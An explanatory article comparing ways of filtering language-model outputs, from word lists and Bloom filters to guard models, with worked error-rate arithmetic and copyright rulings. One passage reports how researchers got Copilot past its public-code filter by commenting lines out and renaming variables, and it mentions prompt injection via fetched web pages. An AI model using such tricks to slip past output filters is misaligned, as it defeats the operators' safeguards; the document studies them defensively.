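# Filtering the outputs of large language models: lists, classifiers, retrieval checks and embedding distance compared

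## What an output filter decides and how its errors are counted

A large language model writes a response one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. An output filter examines the response and allows, blocks or changes it before a person reads it or another program uses it. The system's operator writes a policy that sets out which responses are not allowed. Responses that break the policy are called violating, and all others are called acceptable. An output filter is one kind of guardrail, a wider term for any check on a model's input or output at run time.

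Output filters range in complexity from lists of forbidden words to second language models that read the whole conversation and return a verdict. Most closed models come with built-in safety mechanisms such as input and output filters, according to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of some 45 researchers and practitioners. Developers who build on open models, whose weights anyone can download, have to assemble such protection from tools that often do not work well together.

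### Why operators filter a model that already refuses

Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, but this training has gaps, so an output filter is still useful. Refusal training relies on curated examples, and *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (Cui, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that no curated set can anticipate every harmful request. The survey also collects studies in which further training on harmless material, such as a company might use to adapt a model to its business, weakened the model's refusals.

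How often a model refuses harmful prompts without a filter depends heavily on the model. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) sent 720 harmful prompts to a system built on a very small model (1.5 billion parameters), and it answered 527 of them (73.2%). A filter on the prompts cut that to 17 (2.4%) but raised refusals of 250 harmless prompts from 3 (1.2%) to 27 (10.8%). With a tiered version, which reviewed the response for 79 of the 970 prompts, the system answered 40 harmful prompts and refused 10 harmless ones. These figures count prompts, and an answer to a harmful prompt is not always a violating response, but they suggest that an operator who reviews some responses can filter prompts less strictly.

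A prompt filter also cannot detect a harmful response to an innocent request. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the technical report on an output filter from the company Astroware AI, describes this happening when a conversation escalates slowly, when a role-play drifts, and when the system fetches a web page containing instructions the user never wrote. Another of its examples is a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

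### The path of one response

*How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, documentation from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes how the service filters prompts and responses. The service checks each prompt against all the configured filters in parallel. If any filter flags the prompt, the service discards the model call and sends the user a fixed message. Otherwise the model writes a response, and the service checks that too, then returns it unchanged, masks part of it or replaces it with a fixed message. Blocking a response costs more than blocking a prompt because the operator has already paid for the response.

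Many applications stream text to the screen as the model writes it, so if a filter waits for the end, the customer has already read the answer. The operator can hold the response back until the check is complete, which makes the customer wait, or can run a filter during generation that scores the growing text and stops it partway. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, which documents the filters on its Azure OpenAI service, streamed text reaches the user segment by segment until the filter flags one. Without streaming, a flagged response normally returns no text. If the filtering system is down or too slow, the request completes without filtering, and the only sign is an error message in the data returned with the response.

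### Four tasks that need different comparisons

The answer about the savings account can go wrong in several unrelated ways. It may contain harmful content, such as an insult or encouragement to self-harm. The filter then has to compare the response with a definition of the harm. The topic alone is not enough to decide, since a nurse who asks about overdose thresholds should get an answer. Lenin and colleagues note that acceptable and violating responses about weapons or drugs share their topics and much of their vocabulary. The difference is in how specific and usable the instructions are.

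A response can also fail by straying off topic. A share tip may be appropriate on an investment site but not from a bank's assistant for account questions. To catch this, the filter compares the response with a description, or a set of examples, of what the application is for. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a framework for agents (systems in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks), divides that description into an allowlist of expected characteristics and permitted actions and a blocklist of prohibited ones.

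The response may also reproduce text that it should not contain, such as another customer's account number, a paragraph from an internal memo, or the lyrics of a song. To detect this, the filter compares the response with stored passages or with a pattern, such as the format of an account number. Exact wording provides most of the evidence, unless the model has paraphrased the text.

An answer may also give the early-closure charge as £25 when the bank's terms say £35. The sources don't support that sentence, even though it isn't offensive, off topic or secret. A grounding check tests whether given source texts support an answer, and the texts it needs change with every question. A fixed list of bad examples would not work for this, because the same sentence would become correct if the bank changed the charge to £25.

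Commercial products handle these tasks separately. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists separate filters for harmful content, denied topics, exact words, sensitive information and grounding. Microsoft uses one set of classifiers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and other checks for known text, known code, personal information and groundedness. An accuracy figure for one task doesn't show how accurately a product performs the others.

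### The families of method, and what an embedding is

The oldest approach is matching, in which a program searches the response for forbidden words, patterns or stored passages. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts, usually by giving each a risk score. A guard model is a classifier that is itself a language model, trained or instructed to label prompts or responses as violating or acceptable. Some filters score the text as it is generated. These include probes, small classifiers that take the generating model's internal activations as input, the numbers it computes to produce each token. A grounding check compares the claims in an answer with retrieved texts. An embedding-distance filter scores a response by how close its embedding is to those of a reference set, a stored collection of example texts.

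An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model produces it, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to lie close together. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the bank's reference set holds an approved answer about closing an account, with the embedding (3, 4), and the assistant now writes an answer about early withdrawal, with the embedding (4, 3). Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two. To compute it, multiply the lists position by position, add the products, and divide by the two lengths multiplied together. Each list has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5², so the result is

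(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

A response that recommends buying shares might have the embedding (4, −3). Its similarity to the approved answer is (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0. Similarity depends only on direction, so an embedding of (6, 8) would have a similarity of exactly 1 with (3, 4), though it is twice as long. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so the withdrawal answer is at distance 0.04 and the share recommendation is at distance 1. A filter that flags everything farther than 0.3 from the approved answer passes the withdrawal answer and flags the share recommendation. To cover a new subject, the bank adds an approved answer on it to the reference set, without retraining a model.

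Several families of filter can do the same job. *Persona Guardrail* tried embedding-based retrieval, a language model as classifier, a hybrid of the two and a classifier trained for the purpose. It chose the language model for its balance of speed, simple deployment and ability to generalise across agents.

### Two kinds of error

A filter errs when it lets a violating response through or flags an acceptable one. It can avoid the first error by blocking everything, or the second by passing everything. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* when one filter can avoid both. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden strings and a guard as a computable function that returns 1 (block) or 0 (pass) for each prompt and output. If the model can produce every finite string, an errorless guard exists exactly when the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm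 can determine whether the policy forbids any given string.

The proof uses an errorless guard to build an algorithm that decides the policy. For any string, the algorithm searches through prompts until it finds one that makes the model produce that string, then gives both to the guard. An undecidable policy therefore has no errorless guard. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but idealised policies about whether a statement is true, or what a program will do when run, are undecidable, and every guard for them gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many strings.

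Real systems cap the length of a response, so the set of possible responses is finite and an exact guard exists in principle, though that doesn't make it practical to write. Amer and colleagues also stress that the theorem puts no lower limit on the average error, because infinitely many mistakes can fall on strings that hardly ever occur. They advise that a policy that depends on meaning or effect should state which error rate the operator tolerates, under what use and against what adversary. This advice is sound whether or not one accepts the idealisation.

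### Scores and thresholds

Most filters other than word lists produce a score, and they flag text whose score reaches a set threshold. For example, a filter might give two violating responses risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable responses scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 catches one of the violating responses and flags nothing else. A threshold of 0.3 catches both, but also flags the acceptable response at 0.6. No threshold separates the two groups, so the operator has to choose which errors to accept. The right threshold can also differ between uses of the same model. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model, used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts and 0.8 for responses.

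ROC-AUC, which doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, is the probability that a random violating response gets a higher risk score than a random acceptable one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. The five responses form six pairs of one violating and one acceptable response, and the violating one scores higher in five of them, so the ROC-AUC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The measure is convenient for comparing methods, but it includes performance at thresholds that no operator would use, such as those that flag half of all acceptable responses. Two filters with equal ROC-AUC can perform very differently at thresholds that flag few acceptable responses.

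### Why a good filter can be wrong most of the time it flags

Once the threshold is set, we can calculate the other measures by counting. Suppose the bank's assistant writes 1,000,000 responses, 0.1% of which violate the policy, and the filter flags 95% of the violating responses and 1% of the acceptable ones. The filter then flags 950 of the 1,000 violating responses and lets 50 through. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 acceptable responses.

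| Measure | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | violating responses flagged ÷ all violating responses | 950 ÷ 1,000 = 95% |
| Miss rate | violating responses let through ÷ all violating responses | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
| False positive rate | acceptable responses flagged ÷ all acceptable responses | 9,990 ÷ 999,000 = 1% |
| Precision | violating responses flagged ÷ all flagged responses | 950 ÷ 10,940 = 8.7% |
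| F1 | 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 15.9% |

The miss rate is also called the false negative rate or false-safe rate, and *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, uses "false alarm rate" for the false positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at one threshold, so it stays close to the lower of the two. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is nearly worthless for rare events. It is 99.0% for this filter, but 99.9% for a filter that never flags anything.

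Fewer than one flag in eleven is correct, although both error rates sound small. The reason is the base rate, the share of responses that are violating to begin with. In terms of odds, the relation is

correct flags ÷ false alarms = (violating ÷ acceptable responses) × (recall ÷ false positive rate).

In the example, there are (1 ÷ 999) × 95, or about 0.095, correct flags for every false alarm. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision from 8.7% to 48.7%, while perfect recall would raise it only to 9.1%.

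Low base rates also reduce precision in published tests. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as checkers of bibliographic references, calculated that if 2% of references are faulty, a checker built on GPT-5.1 would have a precision of 4.0%, meaning that about 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. By the formula above, that checker was only about twice as likely to flag a faulty reference as a sound one. Some other models caught at least 89% of the faulty references, but their precision was below 3% because they also flagged so many sound ones. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can foresee unethical actions by an AI system, recalculated precision for a base rate of 8%. None of the models it tested had both a miss rate of at most 25% and a precision of at least 70%. The 8% is the share of user queries that are malicious, which the paper offers only as the closest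 stand-in for the rate of misbehaviour by models.

### Reading published figures

Standard test sets contain a far higher share of violating responses than ordinary traffic does. In the six English sets on which Lenin and colleagues tested their filter, between 16.7% and 57.4% of responses were violating. Over the pooled 12,347 responses, the filter had a precision of 84.1%, a recall of 80.5% and a false positive rate of 14.3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, the bank would get 805 correct flags and roughly 143,000 false alarms, a precision of 0.6%.

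That projection is too pessimistic, because two of the six sets consist mostly of safe responses to harmful-sounding prompts, and few of a bank's customers write such prompts. The false positive rate ranged from zero on one set to 27.0% on another, so it is worth measuring on one's own traffic. Some labels in the test sets are also wrong. When the team reviewed 3,107 apparent mistakes by an earlier version of the filter, it attributed 19.4% at least partly to wrong labels and 18.1% to differences between policies. The team judged these cases by its own rules, so the exact shares should be read with some caution.

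Figures from live traffic look very different. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their filters on prompts and responses raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 from Anthropic's Claude.ai. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a later system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a million exchanges would produce 500 flags, and therefore at most 500 false alarms. Both systems enforce a narrow policy, aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Keeping the rate this low would be much harder under a broad policy on harmful content.

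Readers of any such figure also need to know whether the test labelled prompts or responses. A harmful prompt, such as a request for arson techniques, can receive an acceptable response, such as a refusal. The name of a test set does not always show which was labelled. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a safety classifier, uses HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, to test both prompt and response classification. Responses seem to be harder to classify. On WildGuardTest, which labels both, Astroware's prompt filter reached an F1 of 95.9 and its response filter 71.9, though the two filters are different models with different sets of labels.

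It is not obvious whether an output filter should see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues compared a classifier that judged the response together with its prompt against an earlier pair of classifiers that examined prompt and response separately. Testers asked to break the defences found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against the joint classifier and 13 in 695,000 against the pair. The joint classifier's rate was about half the pair's, but both rates are based on very few cases.

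An output filter can also base its decision on the prompt rather than the response. Lenin and colleagues built 332 pairs of responses. Each pair answered the same prompt, with one safe response and one that became harmful partway through. The first version of their filter flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one. Random errors in judging the responses would have produced that result in at least a few pairs, so the researchers concluded that the filter was relying on the prompt. Operators can test any output filter the same way by giving it a safe and a harmful response to the same prompt.

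## Matching responses against word lists and stored texts

A filter that matches text gives the same result for a response whatever the prompt was, so it can't make the error that Lenin and colleagues found in their classifier. It needs no labelled examples, takes very little compute, and can show the operator exactly which words triggered it. But it compares characters and words, while most policies are about meaning.

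### Word lists and patterns

Suppose the bank doesn't want its assistant to promise investment returns, so it puts "guaranteed return" on its list of forbidden phrases. The filter blocks "This fund offers a guaranteed return of 6%", but it also blocks "No fund can offer a guaranteed return", which is the answer the bank wants customers to get. It misses "You can't lose money on this fund". Adding phrases reduces misses but increases false alarms. Lists therefore work best for strings that have hardly any acceptable use in the application, such as slurs or the code name of an unannounced product.

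A program that searches a response for listed words should first convert the response to lower case and replace characters that look like ordinary letters with the letters they resemble. It should also match whole words, because a plain search for "ass" finds "class" and "assets". Whole-word matching misses plurals and other inflected forms unless someone adds them to the list.

There are too many possible card numbers to list, but they share a format that a regular expression can describe. In the pattern `\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}[ -]?\d{4}`, each `\d{4}` stands for four digits and each `[ -]?` for an optional space or hyphen. The pattern finds 16-digit card numbers, but also any 16-digit parcel number. Card numbers have a check digit that helps to separate the two. Starting from the right, the program doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits.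 A valid card number gives a multiple of 10. For the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the sum is 8 + (7 × 2) + (8 × 1) = 30. Only one random number in ten passes, so the check removes about 90% of the false alarms and keeps every valid card number that fits the pattern.

A pattern match still doesn't show whose number it is. The bank wants its assistant to quote a customer's own account number and never anyone else's, so the filter has to look the number up in the customer's record.

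### Runs of words

Memos and song lyrics are too long for a word list, and a copied passage can begin or end anywhere. A filter can instead cut each stored text into n-grams, overlapping runs of n words, and search the response for them. For example, one of the bank's internal memos contains the sentence "The bank plans to close eleven branches in Wales and southern England." Its 12 words form eight 5-grams. The first covers words 1 to 5, the second covers words 2 to 6, and the last covers words 8 to 12. In general, a text of L words contains L − n + 1 n-grams.

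The sentence "The bank plans to close eleven branches in Wales and southern England" contains eight 5-grams, or runs of five consecutive words. If the assistant copies it but writes "11" for "eleven", the five 5-grams that contain that word no longer match. Three still do: "The bank plans to close", "branches in Wales and southern" and "in Wales and southern England". A filter that flags any shared 5-gram therefore still catches the copy. But if the assistant writes "shut" for "close" and "&" for "and", no 5-gram matches, because each of the eight contains one of those two words.

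A smaller n makes the filter harder to evade but produces more false alarms. "Thank you for getting in touch" is a 6-gram that probably appears in hundreds of the bank's letters. With a larger n, the filter no longer flags such phrases, but it also misses short extracts.

### Distances computed on words

A filter can also measure how far a response is from a stored text. Jaccard overlap is the number of distinct words or n-grams that two texts share, divided by the number of distinct ones in the two texts combined. Jaccard distance is one minus the overlap. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, often divided by the length of the longer text. Like cosine distance, both are distances to a reference, but the program computes them directly on the words. The table compares five possible sentences with the one from the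 memo.

| Sentence in the response | Shared 5-grams | Jaccard distance (5-grams) | Jaccard distance (words) | Edit distance (words, ÷ 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank plans to close 11 branches in Wales and southern England | 3 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The bank plans to open eleven branches in Wales and southern England | 3 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| The bank plans to shut eleven branches in Wales & southern England | 0 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
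| The bank plans to raise mortgage rates in Wales and Scotland | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Eleven Welsh and English branches face closure | 0 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The two word-level measures catch the copy with two changes, which the 5-grams missed, but they give the same score to a harmless change of spelling and to replacing "close" with "open", which reverses the meaning. In the last two rows, the sentence about mortgages reveals nothing from the memo, yet it is closer to the memo than the paraphrase that reveals the secret, so no threshold on either measure flags the paraphrase and passes the mortgage sentence. This is the main reason to consider embedding similarity, which is meant to depend more on content than on wording.

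Edit distance also requires comparing the response with every stored text. With a large collection, it is faster to find a few candidates by their shared n-grams and compute the distance only for those.

### Searching a huge corpus with a Bloom filter

A language model's training data can run to hundreds of gigabytes or more, so a filter that prevents copying from it has to look up n-grams quickly without storing all that text. A Bloom filter does this with a row of bits, all 0 at first, and several hash functions. Each hash function turns an n-gram into the position of one bit, always the same position for the same n-gram. To add an n-gram, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look one up, it computes the positions and reads the bits there.

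Suppose there are 12 bits, numbered 0 to 11, and two hash functions. "The bank plans to close" gives positions 2 and 7, and "branches in Wales and southern" gives 4 and 9. Once the program has added both, bits 2, 4, 7 and 9 are 1 and the rest are 0. An n-gram with positions 4 and 5 can't be in the collection, because adding it would have set bit 5. An n-gram with positions 2 and 9 would be a false positive if nobody had added it, because the other two n-grams have already set both of its bits. False negatives can't occur, because adding an n-gram sets all its bits to 1 and the program never sets a bit back to 0.

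To hold N n-grams with a false positive rate p, a Bloom filter needs

m = −N ln p ÷ (ln 2)² bits and k = (m ÷ N) ln 2 hash functions.

A false-positive rate of 1% requires about 9.6 bits per n-gram and seven hash functions, however long the n-grams are. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built such a filter from runs of ten tokens in the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes. The filter took up 1.6 gigabytes without the 10-grams that appear only once, which models are less likely to memorise. Including them would have increased it to 40.5 gigabytes.

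A false positive rate of 1% applies to each lookup, so the chance of a false match is much higher for a whole response. A response of 200 tokens contains 191 10-grams, and if each has an independent 1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁹¹, or 85%. The team saw the same effect in a set of reference summaries of medical papers, where only 1.7% of the 10-grams matched the filter but 92.3% of the summaries contained at least one match. An operator who wants to block a response after a single match should confirm the match in an exact index or choose a much lower false positive rate. A rate of one in a million takes about 29 bits per n-gram, three times the memory needed for a rate of 1%.

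Measuring matches in tokens also causes problems in languages other than English. In a set of Russian texts, 42.9% of the 10-grams matched. The model's vocabulary was built around English, so it splits a Russian word into many tokens, and ten tokens may cover only one or two common words.

### MemFree and the near-copies that it lets through

Ippolito and colleagues used their Bloom filter in a method called MemFree decoding. Before the model adds a token, the program looks up the 10-gram that the token would complete. If the filter contains it, the program sets the token's probability to zero and the model generates another. A program could instead check the whole response once it is finished, reject it if it appears in the training data, and try again. But this would pass a response that begins as a copy and then departs from the original, and it can leave the user with nothing when the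 model assigns a very high probability to a memorised text. MemFree also adds little computing time, since 10,000 lookups took 49.8 milliseconds on one processor core.

The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, by prompting the models with passages from that training set. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, continued more than 12,000 of the passages word for word without MemFree and four with it. The filter missed those four because they occurred fewer than ten times in the training data, and the researchers had added only 10-grams that occurred at least ten times.

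Many of the filtered responses were still close to the original. The team measured closeness with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of one to four words, and counted anything above 0.75 as copying. With MemFree, the score stayed around 0.6 at every model size. That was a clear reduction for the larger models, but some continuations still differed from the original by only about one token in ten. When the program rules out the most likely token, the next most likely is often a trivial variant, such as "&" for "and", a misspelling or a different punctuation mark. After the variant, the following 10-grams no longer match, and the model can continue the memorised text.

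A related problem is that a model can copy a text in a different style. With no filter in place, the team gave GPT-3 the openings of 42 open-source licences and compared its continuations with the real texts. One version of the model came close enough to count as copying for 30 of the licences. When the team typed the openings in capitals, it did so for 13, and the continuations were in capitals too. A filter that ignores case would catch these copies, but someone has to anticipate each such change of style.

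### Filters in code assistants

Programmers use these filters to avoid copying other people's code without its licence. GitHub, which hosts code, sells an assistant called Copilot that suggests code as the programmer types. According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), developers could, from June 2022, block suggestions of 150 or more characters that matched public code, ignoring whitespace. A year later, GitHub (2023) offered an alternative: Copilot shows the matching suggestion and lists the repositories that contain it. This is often more useful than blocking, since many licences allow reuse if the developer gives credit.

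According to GitHub's documentation, the search finds matches for under 1% of Copilot's suggestions. This figure doesn't show how many copies the search misses. The index covers only public repositories on GitHub, and Copilot doesn't check a suggestion again after the developer edits it.

Ippolito and colleagues found several ways past Copilot's blocking option in 2022. When they typed the beginning of a well-known function from the video game Quake, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they put a comment sign in front of each line, Copilot wrote out the whole function, also as comments. It also completed the function when they gave the variables French names, and it used French names in the rest of the code. Some copies passed without any such trick because Copilot had changed a few capitals or spaces. GitHub may have improved the filter since then, and we can't calculate a miss rate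 from single examples. But renaming variables is easy, and a matcher that compares only literal text will miss it.

### How close a copy the law cares about

In recent European decisions, courts have considered whether the original is still recognisable, which is a looser standard than exact wording. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which represents German music authors, in a case against OpenAI over nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that simple requests, such as asking for a named song's lyrics, produced the words almost exactly. Some responses contained invented passages, mostly near the beginning or end, but the court held that the songs remained identifiable. A filter that compared the whole response with the whole song would have missed these copies, while an n-gram filter with the lyrics in its index would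 probably have caught them. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. Music Week's *GEMA wins court ruling on breach of copyright* reports that OpenAI has appealed.

In an opinion of November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court of Justice of the European Union, considered a Hungarian publisher's claim that Google's chatbot Gemini had reused its news articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), a law firm's summary, he proposed that a paraphrased answer can infringe the publisher's rights if the article's form of expression remains so recognisable that nobody needs to read the original. Under this test, individual words, very short extracts and the reported facts are free to use. A single shared 5-gram would therefore be too little to infringe, but a close paraphrase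 might infringe without sharing any.

Szpunar also gave providers a reason to run filters they know are imperfect. In his view, a provider is responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it has failed to take suitable measures to prevent infringement, and occasional accidents are not decisive. He thought Google seemed to have appropriate safeguards. His opinion does not bind the court, but *Setback for Google* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the court follows its advisers in most cases and will rule in the coming months.

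The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) also relies on output safeguards. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way. Communia (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, points out that the final version has no measure against memorisation inside the model itself. The wording Communia quotes does not require a particular kind of filter or set a miss rate.

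American courts have so far focused on whether training is fair use, and the two judges in Northern California who ruled on that in 2025 disagreed, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*. Outputs may also matter, because Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if it is easy to extract that work in outputs. If they are right, a filter that makes extraction hard could help a provider's case, although a court might consider the model without its filter.

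### Remedies for altered copies

The easiest remedy is to normalise both texts before comparing them. The program can ignore case, punctuation and spacing, write numbers in one form and, in code, replace every variable name with the same placeholder. This would catch most of the accidental changes in the GPT-Neo and Copilot tests, and the French variable names. Ippolito and colleagues recommend borrowing methods from plagiarism detection, a field that has long dealt with reworded text and altered code.

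Another approach is to rewrite the copied text so that the user still gets an answer. BloomScrub, the method in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025), does this after using a Bloom filter to find quotations in the response. Some quotations, such as those made up of names, can't be reworded. The method deals only with direct quotation, and the paper leaves paraphrase as an open problem. A light rewrite might not be enough under a test like Szpunar's.

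Other researchers change the model itself so that it copies less text. *Obliviate* (2025) adjusts the model's parameters to weaken its memory of chosen texts, which removes the need for a blocklist at run time. Zhang, Hu and Wan (2025) argue in *SCOPE* that filters based on matching tokens may miss paraphrases. Their method finds internal features associated with copyrighted passages and suppresses them while the model writes. They report less copying on standard tests with no loss of general ability. Both methods need access to the model's internals, so a bank that rents a closed model from another company can't use them and has to check the finished text.

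## Choosing a classifier or guard model

A classifier can judge a finished response without access to the model that wrote it, so the bank could use one with a rented model. It can also learn from labelled examples that "This fund offers a guaranteed return" breaks the policy and "No fund can offer a guaranteed return" doesn't, a distinction a list of phrases can't make. Operators mostly choose between an encoder with one output per harm category, a guard model trained on a fixed list of categories, and a model that takes the operator's own policy as part of its input. Encoders and fixed-list guard models learn the policy in training, so changing it usually requires more training. A model that takes the policy as input should need only the new policy text, although the evidence for this is mixed.

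### An encoder with one output per category

An encoder is a language model, usually a small one, that turns a whole text into a list of numbers instead of generating new text. To make a filter, developers add one output for each harm category. Each output multiplies the numbers by its own weights and adds up the results to get a raw score, z. The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) then converts z to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a response gets raw scores of −3 for hate, −1.2 for violence and 0.5 for self-harm. The converted scores are 0.05, 0.23 and 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 flags the response for self-harm. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because a response can belong to several categories or to none. The operator can set a separate threshold for each category.

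People label example texts for every category, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs closely match the labels. The model learns the policy only from those labels, so nobody can read or edit the policy in the finished model.

Several companies sell moderation services, in which the customer sends a text and typically gets back one score per category. In *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, a paper from the games platform Roblox, Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective as classifiers with fixed sets of labels. They add that such classifiers struggle with new categories and were not designed for long conversations with language models.

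In *EXPGUARD*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested these services on five public sets of labelled responses. The average F1 was 14.5 for Perspective, 30.7 for Microsoft's Azure service and 33.4 for OpenAI's, against 78.8 for WildGuard, an open guard model. OpenAI's service scored 84.1 on one set and averaged 20.8 on the other four. But on a set of prompts that OpenAI labelled under its own policy, its service scored 79.0 and Azure's 80.6, both ahead of WildGuard's 72.0. The services seem to work well for the harms they were built to detect and to miss many others. Vendors update them, so an operator should repeat such a test before ruling one out.

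### A guard model with a fixed list of categories

Developers build a guard model, such as those in Meta's Llama Guard series, by training an existing language model further on labelled conversations until it reliably writes a verdict. A program fills in a template with an instruction, the list of categories, the user's prompt and the response to be judged. The model then writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the category's code. Including the prompt helps the model judge answers such as "Yes, that would work", which can't be judged without the question. However, Lenin and colleagues found that the model can then rely too heavily on the prompt.

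The template lists the categories, but the model learned what each one covers during training. Nandwana and colleagues therefore say these guard models need new labels or new training when a category is added to the policy.

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba, adds a third verdict, "controversial". The operator can treat controversial responses as violating (strict mode) or acceptable (loose mode), which gives some control over the policy without retraining.

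### From a verdict to a score

Just before a guard model writes the first word of its verdict, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Suppose "unsafe" has a probability of 0.54, "safe" has 0.36, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.10. The program ignores the other tokens and rescales the two that matter:

risk score = 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60.

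The program can also compute the score directly from the logits. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) uses the margin m, which is the logit of "unsafe" minus the logit of "safe". The risk score is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−m). In the example, m is ln(0.54 ÷ 0.36), or 0.41, which again gives 0.60. A margin of zero gives a score of 0.5. The threshold of 0.8 that YuFeng-XGuard used for responses corresponds to a margin of 1.39, where "unsafe" is four times as probable as "safe".

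An operator who looks only at the word the model writes is in effect using a threshold of about 0.5. To use any other threshold, the operator needs the token probabilities, which some hosted models don't return. The program also has to look for the right words, such as PolyGuard's "yes" for harmful and "no" for harmless. When several tokens can stand for the same verdict, Chen and colleagues take the highest logit among them. A score of 0.60 doesn't mean that 60% of such responses violate the policy, so the operator has to choose the threshold using test data.

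### A model that reads the policy at run time

In 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that judges text against a written policy included in the prompt. The bank's policy could prohibit recommending a named investment and allow explaining how a type of investment works, perhaps with an example of each. A program puts this policy, the customer's question and the assistant's answer into one prompt. The model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict in a fixed format, and the program extracts the verdict. When the bank changes its rules, it edits the policy, and the model judges the next response by the new version.

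When a guard model reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning has usually determined the verdict already, so the probability of "unsafe" tends to be close to 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. The operator can instead run the model several times with some randomness and count the "unsafe" verdicts, but this takes several times as much compute.

Even a single run is slow, because the model writes its reasoning one token at a time. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) compared GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning under a fixed policy, with a similar model, CoLaGuard. They trained CoLaGuard on the same written reasoning, then replaced the written steps, one at a time, with internal computation. The finished model takes six internal steps and writes only the verdict, so a reviewer has no explanation to read.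 It matched GuardReasoner's average F1 over ten tests on prompts and responses, ran 12.9 times as fast and used 22.4 times fewer tokens.

Reasoning improves a model's verdicts on some tests but not others. Sai and colleagues list GPT-4o, an older general model from OpenAI, with an average F1 of 74.2 on prompts, and 80.6 when it reasons first. Nandwana and colleagues removed the reasoning from their own guard model's training data and tested the model on responses. F1 fell from 86.0 to 81.6 on one public set, but rose from 79.6 to 82.3 on a set labelled under Roblox's policy. They suggest that the Roblox set may contain more straightforward violations. An operator can test a model with and without reasoning before paying for it on every response.

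### Scores on finished responses

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for guard models that judge complete responses. The table gives F1 for response moderation on six public test sets. The Qwen3Guard rows show the version for finished text in strict mode.

| Model (billions of parameters) | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | XSTest | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuardTest | Average |
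|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard (8) | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 86.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| WildGuard (7) | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 83.2 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6) | 85.0 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 89.7 | 84.2 | 76.3 | 81.3 |
| NemoGuard (8) | 81.4 | 57.6 | 78.5 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| PolyGuard (7) | 71.1 | 63.3 | 79.5 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 77.9 | 72.9 |
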